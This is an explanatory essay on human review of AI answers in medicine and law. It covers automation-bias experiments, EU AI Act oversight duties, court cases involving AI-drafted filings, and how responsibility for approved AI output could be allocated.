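A reviewer can accept a wrong answer without being biased. If a system is right 96% of the time and nothing in a case looks odd, accepting its answer is sensible, even though some accepted answers will be wrong. The reviewer is biased if she has evidence against the answer, such as a leaflet or a blood result, and gives that evidence less weight than she would have on her own. To measure this bias, researchers need to know how she would have judged the same case without the system.

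*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
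| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Long experience clearly helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gaps in the table overstate the harm from bad suggestions, because they also include the benefit of good ones. Separating the two would require knowing the radiologists' accuracy with no suggestion. A product that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases would also be unusually bad, and in practice radiologists might have learned to distrust it.

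Errors in written AI advice can also mislead doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly gave physicians in Pakistan either error-free advice from a language model or advice with clinically significant errors deliberately inserted. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians worked through six invented cases, and about 70% chose to consult GPT-4o. The physicians who received the flawed advice did significantly worse.

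All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they could choose whether to use the model. So training and free choice weren't enough to protect them. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse.

### Forming a view first

An obvious remedy is to have the reviewer commit to her own answer before she sees the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique. It is supposed to make her examine the case properly, so that the AI's answer adds to her opinion instead of replacing it.

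*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested the remedy on an AI system that got steadily worse. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal. The paper calls all of them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half heard the recording and answered before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The other half saw the AI's answer first.

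All the participants read beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which should have been a further warning.

The participants' final answers were 81.5% correct in the first block and 58.3% in the last. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: people and AI together should beat the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than unaided people. In the first block, when the AI was good, the participants missed the first standard, since they would have done better by accepting everything it suggested. In the other three blocks, when the AI was bad, they beat it but missed the second standard because they did worse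 than people had done before seeing its answers.

The trial gave no evidence that answering before seeing the AI's answer helped. In the last block, people who had answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer straight away. On a rough calculation from the reported spreads, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that answering first is harmful.

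Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so any participant who switched to the AI's answer gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Participants' unaided accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment, but their confidence in it did, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants came to doubt themselves more readily than the AI. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, while 37.5% did when asked directly whether anything had changed.

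These results concern sounds, and a study of written answers could turn out differently. A pharmacist who reads that miconazole gel is safe with warfarin can settle the matter by checking the leaflet, whereas a doctor who is unsure about a murmur can only listen again. Reliability also fell in the same order for everybody, so tiredness may explain some of the decline.

Still, the trial exposes a gap in the remedy, because a reviewer who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer can still give in to it. In Shi and colleagues' study, the unaided groups, which recognised more unsafe plans than groups that saw candidate answers, never saw the model's answers.

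A clinic could use a reviewer's first opinion to decide which AI answers need a second reviewer. Suppose a model is right on 96 of 100 two-choice questions, the first reviewer is right on 75%, and their errors are independent. She will disagree with the model on 3 of the 4 questions it got wrong and on 24 of the 96 it got right. If the clinic refers all 27 disagreements to a second reviewer instead of letting the first one change her mind, three of the model's four errors will be checked again, but 24 of the referrals will be unnecessary. As with any other deferral, whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful the errors are and how much work the referrals take.

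### Authority to reject

A clinic can give a reviewer full formal authority to reject AI answers and still make it hard for her to do so. She may see an error, trust her own judgement and approve the answer anyway. Approving a draft takes one click, while rejecting it may mean telephoning the patient, writing an explanation and falling behind on the queue. If she departs from the system's advice and the patient has a stroke, she will have to explain why, but if she follows it and he has a bleed, she can point to the system's advice.

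Researchers have tested this premise least. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 reported a favourable result on their chosen measure, often accuracy or speed on a single task, or how much clinicians liked the system. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety, but few tested them. Only 11 proposed building in ways to contest or override the system, and six proposed monitoring for a decline in performance after installation.

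The favourable results don't show that oversight works, because doctors with AI can outperform doctors without it even if they catch none of the AI's errors. Strong and colleagues also found that trust was measured directly in only 57 studies, most of which used questionnaires. Just six tested whether clinicians trusted the system more when trust was warranted.

A reviewer's authority usually covers only the draft in front of her. If the clinic's system starts to miss drug interactions after an update, the pharmacist may correct three drafts in a week and think of them as separate mistakes, as most participants in the heart-sound trial probably did. Someone who sees every draft and correction would notice the change sooner. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures, which seems right.

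### When the patient is the only reviewer

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health never reach a professional, so they have to judge the answer themselves. Bean and colleagues (2025) studied how well people do this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations and asked them what the problem might be and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a language model, while a control group could use whatever they would normally use at home.

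| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full case | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group. The models had the knowledge, but participants often described their symptoms incompletely and didn't always pick the right one from the model's several suggestions. The models are now old, and better ones may ask better questions. The experiment still shows that a model's score on cases with complete information can be a poor guide to how well a person will do with the model's help.

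A pharmacist knows which facts are missing from a question, which is a good argument for professional review. The argument is weaker when the reviewer sees only the finished draft of the answer. If a man left out his head injury because he didn't know it was important, the reviewer can't tell that from the draft, so she has to be able to ask him.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns much of the argument from approval into legal duties for high-risk AI systems. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The article lists what overseers must be able to do, and the right-hand column below suggests what each item could mean for the clinic.

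| The person must be able to | In the clinic |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice malfunctions | The pharmacist sees its recent error rate by type of question |
| Stay aware of automation bias | The clinic plants an occasional error and tells her whether she caught it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what a stated confidence of 90% is worth |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Rejecting a draft is as easy as approving it |
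| Stop the system safely | She can halt all answers about anticoagulants |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic would break this rule if it had an untrained receptionist review the system's drafts, or if it forbade the pharmacist to reject them.

The law does less to ensure that oversight succeeds. It sets no target for the share of errors reviewers should catch. On automation bias, it requires only awareness, which may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had plenty of training in AI and still did worse with flawed advice. Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone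 acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law. In the original Act, these included many medical devices. The second is AI for certain sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, the triage of emergency patients and the administration of justice. Systems in the second group can be exempt from the high-risk category if they do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't pose a significant risk.

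A clinic's system that recommends whether to stop an anticoagulant would probably count as a medical device and so as high-risk. A general chatbot that the man uses at home probably would not, because its developer doesn't offer it for medical use. Article 14 may therefore protect him least when nobody else is checking the answer.

These duties don't apply yet. The original Act would have brought them in from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a patient harmed by an approved answer has to rely on older rules about negligence, professional conduct and defective products.

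### Lawyers and judges

The Act's list covers systems that help judges or arbitrators research facts and law or apply the law to a case, but not a law firm's own research tool. So Article 14 will apply to a judge's use but not a lawyer's, even though the two may use the same software on the same dispute. The introduction to the Act adds that the final decision in court must remain with a human.

In law, the main safeguard is the old rule that a lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, one lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief and another signed it without reading the decisions it cited, several of which did not exist. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 because lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate.

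The lawyer who signed the filing had time and authority, and he could have found the error by searching for the cases, but he didn't look. Holding the signer responsible works well in a case like this, because a lawyer who expects a fine for an invented citation has a good reason to spend a minute checking it.

Judges can fail in the same way. In October 2025, two US federal judges explained in letters to the Senate why they had withdrawn rulings that contained errors. Members of their staff had used AI to help with drafts. Both courts had a review procedure and competent people to carry it out, but they published the drafts before the usual checks.

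A judge who does read the draft may still miss an omission. Suppose a system summarises 2,000 pages of evidence about whether a care home should have prevented a resident's fall, and it leaves out a nurse's note that the handrail was loose. The judge could check every citation in the summary, find them all accurate, and still not learn of the note. The opposing lawyers are a better safeguard, because one side has a strong interest in finding the note and either side can appeal. A patient usually has no one comparable searching the records for him, so an omission in the clinic's draft is more likely to go unnoticed.

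The duty to give reasons also helps, but only if the judge works them out herself. If the system drafts the reasons as well as the conclusion, a convincing explanation no longer shows that she thought the case through. She could write down the decisive facts before opening the draft, though the heart-sound trial doesn't show that she would stick to them.

### Can a reviewer answer for what she can't verify?

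Strong and colleagues found 13 studies that held the clinician responsible for the final decision, whatever part the AI had played. One good reason for this is that a harmed patient needs someone who can explain what happened, and a model can't lose its licence or offer a meaningful apology. The clinician also knows the patient or can call them. If only the software company were liable, clinic staff would have little reason to stop a bad answer.

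The last of these reasons depends on what a threat of blame can achieve. It can make a reviewer do a check she would otherwise have skipped, but it can't help her see an error that looks exactly like a correct answer. The doctors who signed the discharge summaries in the children's hospital were responsible for real records, and they still missed 16 of the 22 wrong expansions. A stronger threat of blame might have persuaded them to open the old notes, but only if they had the time.

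Fear of blame may also lead a pharmacist to reject sound drafts, or to add so many warnings that the man can't find the advice. A company that knows the pharmacist will take the blame has less reason to fix its product. Two of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed describe clinicians keeping formal responsibility while developers, vendors and workflow designers gain increasing influence over their decisions.

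A fairer rule would hold the reviewer responsible only for errors she could reasonably have found with the time and information she had. Whoever could have prevented the other errors would be responsible for those.

| Error in the approved answer | Could the pharmacist have found it? | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| It cites a trial that doesn't exist | Yes, in a minute | The pharmacist |
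| It turns "PE" into the wrong disease | Only by opening the old record | The pharmacist if she had access and time, otherwise the clinic |
| It fails to ask about his head injury | Only by asking him herself | The clinic, if she had no way to reach him |
| It misses an interaction because an update made the system worse | This one, perhaps, but not the pattern | The developer and the clinic, which could have monitored it |

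A drawback of this rule is that the pharmacist, the clinic and the developer may all blame one another when the man complains. The clinic could spare him this by accepting liability for every answer it sends and then settling with the developer and its insurers. He would have one place to complain to, and the pharmacist would not have to pay for a fault she could not have found.

A clinician would still be responsible for her signature on an AI answer she can't verify, because by signing she tells the patient that somebody has checked it. If she has had thirty seconds and no access to his records, that isn't true, and she should refuse to sign. The clinic has to let her refuse without penalty, and it shouldn't send him the answer under her name.
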